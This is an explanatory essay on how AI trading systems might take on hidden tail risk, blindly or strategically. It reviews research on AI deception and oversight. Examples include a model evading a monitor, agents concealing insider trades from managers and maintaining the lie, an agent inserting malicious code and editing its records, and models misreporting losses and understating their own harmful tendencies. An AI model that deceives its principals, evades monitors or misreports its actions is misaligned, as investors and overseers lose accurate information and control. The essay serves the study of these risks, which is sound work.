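The free agent had learned to spoof, though none of its 768 numbers represents deception or other traders' beliefs. American regulators have said that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, so Byrd thinks an agent that spoofs inadvertently may not currently break the law.

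The free agent also suffered rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd suspects that these happened when other traders accepted bids that the agent would otherwise have cancelled. If so, the agent had taken on tail risk as a by-product of spoofing. If an agent had not suffered such a loss during training, its table would not have reflected one. Both guided versions avoided these losses, although Byrd had designed the guidance only to discourage spoofing.

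The experiment shows that unwitting manipulation is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often it would occur, because Byrd first checked that spoofing was profitable in his market and then gave the agent the actions needed to spoof. He also acknowledges that the guidance can only stop behaviour the detector recognises.

### Would a better objective fix the search?

One could object that the designer chose a bad measure in all these examples. The Sharpe ratio and average profit don't measure extreme losses separately. A common alternative, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average result in the worst cases, often the worst 5%.

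On a record without a crash, a script that maximised CVaR would be even more likely to choose a loaded rule. The worst 5% of twenty quarters is a single quarter. A typical loaded rule that survived gained about 1.1% in its worst quarter, while a typical honest rule lost about 6.5%. An honest rule has a slightly less than even chance of beating 1.1% in any one quarter, so its chance of doing so in all twenty is about 1 in 1.6 million.

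The ranking reverses when the crash is counted at its true probability. In the worst 5% of quarters, a loaded rule then loses about 40% on average, and an honest one loses 7%. So a tail-sensitive objective works very well if the data include the tail.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, held the objective fixed and tested how much the data matter. Their agent manages the risk of a dealer who trades options with clients. The standard method is delta hedging, in which the dealer trades the index to offset his options' gains and losses. Lo's second fund used the same method to copy an option. Each day the agent could hedge more or less than the standard amount. It saw only the index level and the options' overall sensitivity to it.

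The researchers trained each version of the agent to reduce its losses in the worst 5% of outcomes, and changed only the market it trained in. They then tested every version on real S&P 500 data from January 2018 to August 2023, which includes the Covid crash and the 2022 fall in share prices.

| Training market | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Real prices and option quotes, 1996–2017 | 3.3% smaller |
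| Real prices, with option values from a formula | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulation with changing volatility | 1.1% smaller |
| Simulation with constant volatility | 1.0% larger |

In the simulation with constant volatility, prices never jump and there are no prolonged crises. An agent trained there still has a worst 5% of outcomes to learn from, but those outcomes are only runs of ordinary bad days. It learned to hedge almost exactly as delta hedging, the standard method, would. Even a version given the true volatility of the test period, which nobody could have known in advance, only matched delta hedging. The agent trained on real history learned to tilt its hedge slightly towards falling prices, most strongly after the index had already fallen.

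These results partly support the objection, because an agent with good data and a tail-sensitive objective did hedge better against tail losses. But the improvement was small. Its tail loss was 8.9% smaller than with delta hedging in volatile, falling markets, and 7% to 10% larger in rising markets. All the test results also come from a single stretch of history. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling blocks of about three months, the range of plausible effects included zero.

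A more accurate Sharpe ratio wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated several trading styles with the same true Sharpe ratio and the same volatility over three years. One style, which resembles selling options, had severe peak-to-trough losses about 30% deeper than the standard bell-curve model predicts. The true ratio is enough to reject the loaded rules in the example with 10,000 rules, but it won't be enough for every strategy.

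### How much a crisis can teach

Real history is the best training data in that experiment, but it contains few disasters. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that a typical rich country has one systemic financial crisis every 43 years. Chen and colleagues trained on 22 years of data, and a period that long would contain about half a crisis on average.

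They also argue that an AI trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the crisis that followed. The data included the subprime loans, the CDOs and the guarantees attached to them, but no earlier example of these failing together.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, add that the few crises on record aren't very informative, because each differs from the last in its details. Banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day, when they all try to sell at once. No data set shows how a given bank will behave on that day, and the bank probably doesn't know either. A program that learns from the 999 days therefore learns about behaviour that stops when the crisis starts.

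This may be too pessimistic for some kinds of tail risk. The options agent was trained on data up to 2017 and still did somewhat better than delta hedging in the crash of 2020, which had an entirely different cause from the crisis of 2008. Sharp falls in share prices are more common than banking crises, and they resemble each other enough for a hedging program to learn something from them. The argument is stronger for positions like those at UBS, where the loss depended on a chain of contracts that had never existed before.

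### Adding a crash by hand

If the data contains no crash, the designer can simulate one. The script could calculate how the value of each rule's holdings would change if share prices fell 30% in a week. Rules that sell puts would show enormous losses, and the script would reject them even though no such fall appears in the twenty quarters.

A stress test of this kind removes only the rules that fail in scenarios somebody thought to include. Suppose it catches 99 of the 100 loaded rules and misses one that would fail only if, say, a currency peg broke. That rule still has a 67% chance of going twenty quarters without a crash, and if it does, it will almost certainly have the highest Sharpe ratio. Removing 99% of the loaded rules therefore reduces the chance of picking one from nearly 100% to 67%.

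The designer also has to decide how likely the invented crash is. At the true 2% a quarter, the loaded rules have a much worse Sharpe ratio than the honest ones. But if the designer puts the chance below about 0.75% a quarter, or once in 33 years, the loaded rules have the better ratio again. CVaR leaves more room for error, since the script then rejects the loaded rules unless the estimate is below about 0.4% a quarter, or once in roughly 60 years. A designer who used the figure of one crisis in 43 years would therefore pick a loaded rule when using the Sharpe ratio and an honest one when using CVaR. As with the example fund, twenty quarters without a crash provide little evidence about which estimate is right.

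## Would a capable trading system load risk blindly, strategically or both?

A search through fixed trading rules can't anticipate a crash that is missing from its data. A more capable system might know about past crashes, predict how other traders will react to the next one, and model the people who check its trades. It could still take on hidden tail risk unwittingly, or as part of a plan. So far, this debate is mostly about hypothetical systems.

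### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall describes two such systems in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system. He called it a thought experiment and said he wasn't seeing these risks in the market at the time.

Val learns to estimate the fair value of assets from past prices and economic data, then buys those that are cheap and sells those that are expensive. In a long calm period Val beats human traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. As more money goes into the same trades, each one earns less, and the firm must borrow more to keep up its returns. If a trade earns 1%, a fund needs positions worth 10 times its capital to report a 10% return, ignoring interest. If the trade earns only 0.2%, the fund needs positions worth 50 times its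 capital to report the same return, and a 2% fall in their value then wipes it out.

Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia's financial crisis. The fund's risk calculations did not go back as far as the turbulence of 1987. Val could also fail without a crisis. In 2014, researchers made changes to a picture of a panda that were too small for people to notice, and a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. Hall worries that a tiny change in prices could similarly flip Val from buying to heavy selling.

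Flo trades on what other traders are about to do. If it predicts that a fund will have to sell, it sells first, even when the asset is already cheap. Flo may learn that it profits most in turmoil, and then that its own trades can make turmoil worse. Hall points out that the resulting incentive to worsen turmoil could stay hidden until a shock hits.

Val's owner suffers the first losses when Val fails, whereas Flo's owner profits from the crash and everyone else bears the losses. The public is therefore the principal who matters in Flo's case, and Flo's returns might look excellent even after the disaster.

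Hall's description of Flo fits more than one of the four states. Flo might only have learned to sell whenever prices drop quickly, without any internal representation of a market collapse. Or it might predict the collapse and sell because of it. Both versions behave normally when the market is normal.

| System | State |
|---|---|
| Val, in conditions unlike its training data | Unwitting |
| Val, if it registers that conditions are unfamiliar and trades on without checking | Reckless |
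| Flo, with a learned habit of selling into sharp falls | Unwitting |
| Flo, if it predicts the collapse and makes no effort to hide its trades | Knowing but open |
| Flo, if it also disguises its trades from regulators | Knowing and concealed |

Some evidence supports the version of Flo that only has a habit. Hall cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI traders earned almost as much as a full cartel, although nobody had primed them to collude. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for profit may inadvertently learn to exploit how its own orders move prices. The agent in that paper must start and finish with no holdings, so it can't profit just by owning something that goes up. But the researchers trained it to manipulate the price, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what an agent with an ordinary trading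 task would learn.

Hall wants firms to test whether a system like Flo values compliance or only "not getting caught". Suppose a breach would earn $2 million and the fine is $10 million. A system that only wants to avoid the fine will comply if it puts the chance of detection at 90%, because the expected fine is $9 million, but will break the rule at 10%, when the expected fine is $1 million. A system that values compliance will obey in both cases. A test that the system recognises can't distinguish the two, because both will comply when detection seems likely. A version of Flo with only a trading habit makes no such calculation, and might break the rule even during a test.

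### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which is about society as a whole rather than trading.

In Part I, people use machine learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what people care about. One of his examples is increasing someone's wealth on paper instead of their real control over resources. The example fund increases wealth on paper every quarter until it fails. At first people notice such problems and improve the measures, but eventually improving them also becomes too complex for human reasoning and requires its own trial and error.

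Part II is about policies that seek influence, meaning the power to affect what happens later. Such a policy would score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so training can't easily remove it. Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy makes seeming trustworthy its best strategy. The policy behaves well for as long as doing so helps it gain influence. Christiano expects it to stop when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

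This makes a good record even less informative than for the example fund. That fund has the same 2% chance of ruin every quarter, so each quarter it survives is at least weak evidence that the odds aren't much worse. An influence-seeking policy fails when conditions change, and it could have any number of good years before they do.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and fewer would match what its designers intended. But training gradually modifies policies that already do well, so it might find one that roughly pursues the intended goal before influence-seeking policies become sophisticated enough to score highly. He still thinks it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

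Part I and Part II both involve deception, so deception alone doesn't separate Val, who seems to fit Part I, from Flo, who seems to fit Part II. Part I includes manipulation and deception "continuously improving by trial and error". For instance, a police force judged on complaints and on how safe people feel ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Christiano also sees no clean line between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure at all. If a fund with an excellent record suddenly collapses, the collapse doesn't show which of these happened.

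### Concealment without a concealer

Trial and error can produce concealment even when the system has no representation of the person it misleads. The script described earlier searches 10,000 trading rules, 100 of which carry hidden tail risk. Suppose 90 of those 100 sell put options, and the other 10 get the same payoff by buying shares as prices fall and selling them as prices rise. The risk department rejects every rule that holds options positions. The remaining 10 pass, and if they crash independently, the chance that at least one survives twenty quarters is over 99.99%. The script will then almost certainly choose a rule whose risk does not appear in its list of holdings.

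This rule's risk is hidden because the risk department removed every rule whose risk it could see. An investigator who found the rule might mistakenly think that someone had designed it to get past the department.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play shows a conditioned response, if it isn't thinking about its owner's beliefs. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, because he acts on a prediction of what his opponent will believe. The disguised trading rule deceives passively, like the stick insect.

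A learning system can be harder to classify as blind or strategic. Smith and his co-authors discuss a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the favouritism, or it may have learned a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

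*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the withheld fact, the fact mattered, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding. By that standard the script conceals nothing, though its investors are as badly informed as they would be if it had concealed the risk.

### When selection rewards fooling the evaluator

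In the risk department example, selection works on a fixed list of rules. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, while humans decide each system's share of computing power, which is its fitness. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself.

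If fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both, and it can favour a deceptive system over a more useful honest one. Suppose an honest system scores 5 for usefulness, while a deceptive one scores 4 for usefulness and 2 for deception. If both copy themselves in proportion to fitness, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 6/5 every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, deceptive systems make up about 94% after forty generations.

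Harris thinks that attributing intentions to machines is unhelpful here, and his proof doesn't require intentions. The systems in the model can't adjust to what humans do, so the deceptive ones spread without responding to their evaluators. The result depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness, but deception would reduce fitness if evaluators caught most of it and cut off the systems responsible.

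Another of Harris's results is closer to hidden tail risk. If there is no limit to how bad the outcome for humans can be, it can be catastrophic even when fitness is at its maximum. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 top-scoring systems each do 10 units of good and the last one does harm. The average outcome is about 9.9 if that system does 100 units of harm and about −990 if it does a million, but the scores look the same in both cases.

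Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for charming an evaluator. It would not help with tail risk if the criterion were a trading record that contained no crash, because the script's loaded rules win on that measure even with no evaluator to charm.

### A decision rule that nobody can read

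In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that delegating to an AI poses a different kind of problem from the familiar one of employing a trader. He wrote the paper for the Jackson Hole symposium, where Rajan had warned about tail risk 21 years earlier.

An employer and a human trader have different information, but they describe the world in the same terms. The trader may hide his skill or how hard he works, and the employer can respond with contracts and audits. An AI agent's decision rule is itself hidden, because nobody can translate it into human concepts. The system may pursue an objective its designers specified incompletely, though it doesn't shirk. An audit produces observations that the auditor can't interpret. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this, because the explanation comes from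 the same opaque process and nothing ensures that it is true.

Brunnermeier calls the result asymmetric understanding. The AI can reliably predict how people will respond, while people systematically misread the AI, even with their best account of it. His example is a 2016 Go match in which professional commentators thought a move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake and only later saw its value. The asymmetry ended once they understood the move, but people might not understand what a trading system was doing until after a crash.

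Directors at UBS may not have understood their own CDO desk either, but a colleague could have explained to them in an afternoon how a super-senior tranche fails. Lo's second fund was also disguised, but an expert who saw its formula would have recognised a sold put. By contrast, on Brunnermeier's account, an investor could have the AI's entire decision rule and learn nothing from it.

Asymmetric understanding requires that the AI understands what it is doing, so it fits a strategic version of Flo much better than it fits Val. Brunnermeier's example of a system that goes wrong in a changed market differs from both. A system might be trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns during decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-term bonds, or "staying long duration", worked throughout, so the system may have learned that as its goal. If its bonds gain about 15% for each percentage point that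 rates fall, a decline of 0.2 points a year adds 3% annually. If rates then rose 3 points, the bonds would lose roughly 45%.

When rates turn, Val would forecast badly, but the bond system might forecast the loss correctly and keep its bonds anyway, because it learned to treat holding them as a goal. Its forecast would then have no effect on its choice, as with the manager who sells options because his firm's formula calls for it. This isn't deliberate loading, because the system isn't taking the risk at other people's expense for its own gain, but better information about crashes wouldn't make it sell.

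Brunnermeier also describes hidden tail risk that arises with no intent to deceive. A system told to maximise returns within a value-at-risk limit may find strategies with low measured risk and terrible losses beyond the measure's cutoff. The example fund would pass a quarterly limit set at the 95% level, because its 2% chance of ruin lies entirely within the 5% of outcomes that the measure ignores. It would fail at the 99% level, but a strategy with a 0.9% chance of ruin would pass.

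### What a system might do about a crash it foresees

A capable planner that foresees a crash could avoid the risk, disclose it or exploit it, depending on its objective.

Suppose a system knows the example fund's odds and can choose between that strategy and a safe one that earns 1% a quarter. Over five years, $100 grows to an average of $122 in the safe strategy and $120.60 in the risky one. A system that maximises investors' average wealth would choose the safe strategy. Now suppose investors leave any fund that gains less than 50% in five years. The safe strategy is certain to lose them, while the risky one has a 67% chance of keeping them. A system trying to keep managing the money would take the risk because it knows the odds. It would also have a reason not to disclose the 2% risk, since doing so might drive investors away.

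Greater capability makes a system safer only if its objective includes tail losses. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) warns that agents trained for average performance can look competitive and still suffer catastrophic losses.

A trading system with general knowledge could still load risk unwittingly. A language model has probably read about the crashes of 1987 and 2008, but further training on trading profits can still teach it habits unrelated to what it has read. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, notes that agents trained with reinforcement learning can exploit quirks in a simulated market and then fail catastrophically when conditions change.

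### Doubts about strategic aims

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that it is a conceptual mistake to treat threats or deception by language models as signs of malign agency. The models have learned from records of human dealings, which contain coercion as well as cooperation, and under pressure they reproduce what people have done in similar positions. On this view, a language model that left sold options out of a letter to investors would be following a human pattern rather than pursuing a hostile goal.

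This is a good argument against inferring malice, but it doesn't rule out strategic behaviour. Sornette and colleagues themselves write that models "instrumentally select locally effective actions" from the strategies they have learned. A model could therefore choose concealment because it works, without having any goal beyond its assigned task. The two accounts predict different behaviour, since a system that only imitates should hide risk mainly where people have hidden it, whereas a planner could also invent new methods.

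Brunnermeier, who takes strategic AI seriously, points out that many current agents don't simply maximise one number, because instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape what they do. He also describes an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This is evidence that a current system can disguise what it has done. We can't infer much from it about how often one would do so in ordinary use, because the evaluators had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and the task did not involve trading.

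### Both at once

Blind selection can also produce systems that plan. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies language-model agents that adapt while competing in a bidding task, and concludes from their written reflections that they deceived deliberately rather than by error. The reflections are weak evidence, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its behaviour. Still, competition could plausibly keep agents that win by anticipating what others will believe.

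A firm that tries out many capable systems and keeps the best performers could therefore end up with both kinds. Suppose 100 of its systems use the example fund's strategy, 50 of them unwittingly and 50 deliberately. After five years without any checks, about 67 are left, half of each kind. If a review also catches half of the unwitting systems but only a tenth of the deliberate ones, which anticipate it, about 47 are left, and 64% of them are deliberate. A stricter review that catches 90% of the unwitting systems and half of the deliberate ones makes the firm safer by leaving only about 20, but 83% of those are deliberate systems that know how to pass it.

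## Language models that hide a trade, and models that report their own appetite for risk

Val and Flo are hypothetical, but researchers can already test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hide what they know. They can also ask a model about its appetite for risk and compare the answer with its behavior. Neither kind of experiment has dealt directly with hidden tail risk, but both bear on whether an AI system could knowingly take such a risk and conceal it.

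### An insider tip

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trading system at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. While Alpha was under pressure to perform, someone called Sally told it about an unannounced merger. Alpha could trade on the tip and then had to report to its manager, Amy.

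GPT-4 sometimes made the trade and left the tip out of its report, although no one had instructed it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that how often it traded depended heavily on its instructions. Some versions of the instructions encouraged profit, and others strongly discouraged insider trading.

The experiment shows that a language model can conceal something from its principal without being told to. It doesn't show that a model would take on tail risk, because an insider trade is not a tail risk. A trader who knows that a merger is coming is less likely than usual to lose money, and he hides the source of his information rather than a rare loss.

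### The same test in 2026

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all newer than the original GPT-4 but well behind the strongest systems of 2026. Each model saw a public recommendation to hold the shares and the secret news of the merger. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone. They also tested teams of three agents, and used another language model to judge the results.

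| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, hid or misrepresented the tip in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept up the deception when the manager asked | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Models that made the trade nearly always hid the reason, so the teams' higher total comes almost entirely from trading more often.

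The gap between teams and single agents was widest under an existential threat, when teams traded in 95.6% of runs and single agents in 41.5%. Even with ethical instructions, teams under this threat traded, lied and stuck to the lie in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents.

Onyame and colleagues found that team members developed shared cover stories, but the division of labour may explain part of the increase in trading. One agent was assigned to gather and pass on relevant market signals, both public and private, so the agent who made the decision received the tip through a colleague's ordinary work. An agent working alone had to decide whether the tip was relevant.

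Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced how often single agents traded on the tip from 35% of runs to 24%. False reports fell from 32% of all runs to 19%. About four-fifths of the remaining trades still came with a false report, so the training reduced false reports mostly by preventing trades. A second stage of training cut persistent deception much further, to 6% of runs for single agents and 15% for teams.

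### Was the concealment deliberate?

Some of the models wrote out private reasoning before answering. When Amy asked one Llama model whether it had known about the merger, it wrote that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then told her that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity. Taken at face value, this exchange shows the model strategically concealing a tip it knew was improper.

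Shkolnikov thinks that such transcripts prove less than they seem to. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, even though it has no bias toward misleading anyone. A language model's output also depends on chance. The model scores the possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely. The output can therefore be false even when the model scored the true answer higher.

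To get around this, he measured the scores directly in two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both had received the tip and traded, and the question was whether they had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy already knew about Sally's message, and in the other she knew only what was in the report.

Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, when Amy didn't already know. Random answers would show no such difference. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model's answer can depend on whether it would mislead someone, and it resembles the behavior Hall worried about, in which systems only avoid being caught. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively phrased ones.

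Other results fit less well with a calculated attempt to protect profits. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns made both models favour concealment more, even when concealment would forfeit the gains from the trade. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register which answer would cost money.

He also compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive for concealment with one that also supplied a tactic, crediting the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so these models were much more willing to conceal the trade when they were told how than when they had to devise a method themselves.

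Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far shows that a deceptive goal belongs to the model itself. The goal may come from the role in the prompt or from similar stories in the training data. The same difficulty applies to the unsanctioned agent actions that AI developers disclosed in July and August 2026. A motive that investigators infer from an agent's logs may be the goal in its task prompt, as he argues about the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

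A dishonest goal that comes from the role may at least be easier to deal with, since a different prompt might remove it.

### Models trained on risky choices

A model can also acquire an attitude to risk that no one has described to it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and co-authors (2025) trained language models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one. The examples never said that the choices were risky or that the model liked risk. When asked about itself, a model trained this way could describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

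Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model. They asked it questions of three kinds:

- whether it preferred risk or safety, to be answered in one word;
- which way it thought its training had taught it to choose between two lotteries;
- how risk-seeking it was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

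All of the model's answers on the test questions matched its training, even when the researchers changed only a tiny part of the model, in one layer. They got the same result by leaving the model's parameters alone and adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. As a check, they asked the questions about risk while using steering vectors from models trained to write insecure code. Only 10% or 11% of the answers then counted as self-aware, so not every trained change makes a model call itself risk-seeking.

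Answers to the first question are weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that has learned to pick the risky option may answer "risk" to "risk or safety?" because the question looks like another choice between a risky option and a safe one. Answers to the second question are harder to explain this way because it is about the training, but its wording also reveals that there was some training to guess about.

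A follow-up by Plunkett and others, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes, is more convincing. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights, so a model might learn to give price three times as much weight as size. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, general knowledge of how AI systems behave would not have helped the models report them.

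These experiments suggest that a model that learned to favor risk in training might be able to report it, so self-reports could help detect the problem. But the lotteries had stated odds, whereas a trading model trained on twenty calm quarters would have seen only that some strategies pay steadily and others don't. If asked about risk, it might sincerely describe itself as cautious because it had learned to prefer smooth returns. That description of its preference would be accurate, but it wouldn't warn the investor about a crash.

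### When a model's description and its behaviour differ

A model's description of itself can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied steering vectors to four small models that had no special training in risk. They measured behaviour with two games psychologists use on people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Each step in either game brings more reward and more danger. They measured self-description with two standard questionnaires.

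| Source of the steering vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own riskier choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |

The researchers counted a change only if it was much larger than the changes random vectors produced. When they combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, and pointed the two in opposite directions, the models' play contradicted their self-descriptions in 69% to 89% of combinations.

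This seems to contradict the lottery experiments, where training on choices alone changed what the model reported. But the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues took from a model's own choices were very specific to one game and kept only 7% of their effect in the other. They may have captured something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general taste for risk. Training on many different lotteries, which have risk in common, probably teaches something closer to the general concept used in the questions. A model that takes on tail risk because of a narrow trading habit might be more like the card-playing model than the lottery-trained one.

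Ordinary behaviour is also harder for a model to describe than a strong habit that researchers have just trained into it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback or break a rule, and compared the predictions with measured rates. The models tested included three of 2026's leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

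The correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves did at least as well too. The predictions seemed to reflect something about how AI assistants behave, but little about what made each model different. The leading models were no better at this.

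The test is stricter than the lottery questions, which only measure a model's general tendency. Suppose a model gambles in 80% of financial decisions and 60% of medical ones, but reports 70% for both. It describes its overall appetite for risk correctly, but scores zero on this test because its reports don't show that it gambles more in financial decisions. A fund's investors may find the overall tendency useful, but the model's behaviour in a crisis matters more to them.

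The errors also tended to make the models look better behaved than they were. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour as 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, one of the harmful-behaviour tests, they understated their actual rates by 42 points. The understatement need not be deliberate, since training rewards models for presenting themselves as well-behaved. An investor who asks a trading model whether it takes dangerous risks should still expect an answer that is too reassuring.

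### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*.

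In a second Anthropic result, which is closer to hidden tail risk, models rewarded in training for using the hints learned to use them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A trading model that learned from reward to favour loaded strategies might likewise justify its trades with sensible reasons that have little to do with why it makes them.

Young later ran a similar test on 12 models, with less bleak results. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the stated reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The model may also have changed, and his judge may have accepted looser mentions. A second method of scoring the same cases gave 82.6% overall, so the choice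 of judge made a large difference. These figures are better evidence of which hints models tend to leave out than of how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

The models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The second hint resembles an insider tip, and the Llama model in the trading experiment also discussed its tip explicitly in its private reasoning.

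A model's reasoning can mention things that its answer to the user leaves out. Using a rough count of keywords, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short, and nobody had asked the models for their reasons, whereas the manager in the insider-trading test asked directly.

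*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. A person who hears an expert's opinion, works through the problem again and changes their mind might describe only the second attempt. That account would be incomplete, but the person could still have taken the steps it describes.

The explanations a model gives afterwards are even less reliable. Shkolnikov asked his two models to secretly choose a number from one to ten and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When he later asked which number they had chosen, the models named one anyway, with answers spread across the ten options. When he had put a secret number in the conversation beforehand, they recalled it almost perfectly.

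If someone asks a trading model after a crash whether it had foreseen the loss, the model could invent its answer in the same way. Its reasoning from before the trade is better evidence. If that reasoning mentions the danger of a crash, the model probably represented the danger, although this may not have affected its choice. The model may also have taken a crash into account without mentioning it.

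### A choice between open and hidden tail risk

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model chooses between a tail risk its principal can see and one its principal can't, though several studies come close.

*LiveOption* (2026) has language models trade options alongside a holding of shares. Models told to hedge bought puts, which gained value when prices fell in February and March, then lost those gains when markets settled. They were buying insurance against a crash, which Lo's fund sells. The benchmark measures how well models use options, so a model has no particular reason to hide a position.

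In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models acted as financial manager of a company that made profits for two years and then losses for three. All four reported the profits correctly but sometimes reported the losses as profits. When the researchers asked about the false reports, three of the models insisted they had not altered the data, even when shown evidence. Each model did the task only five times, so the rates of false reporting are rough. The losses the models hid had already happened, whereas the manager of a fund with hidden tail risk can send out accurate accounts until the crash.

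Studies of models' appetite for risk may misclassify hidden tail risk as caution. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) has models divide money between assets of low, medium and high volatility, and measures risk-taking mainly by the share they put in the most volatile asset. By this measure, a model that put everything into the example fund would look extremely cautious until the crash, because the fund's returns are smooth until then.

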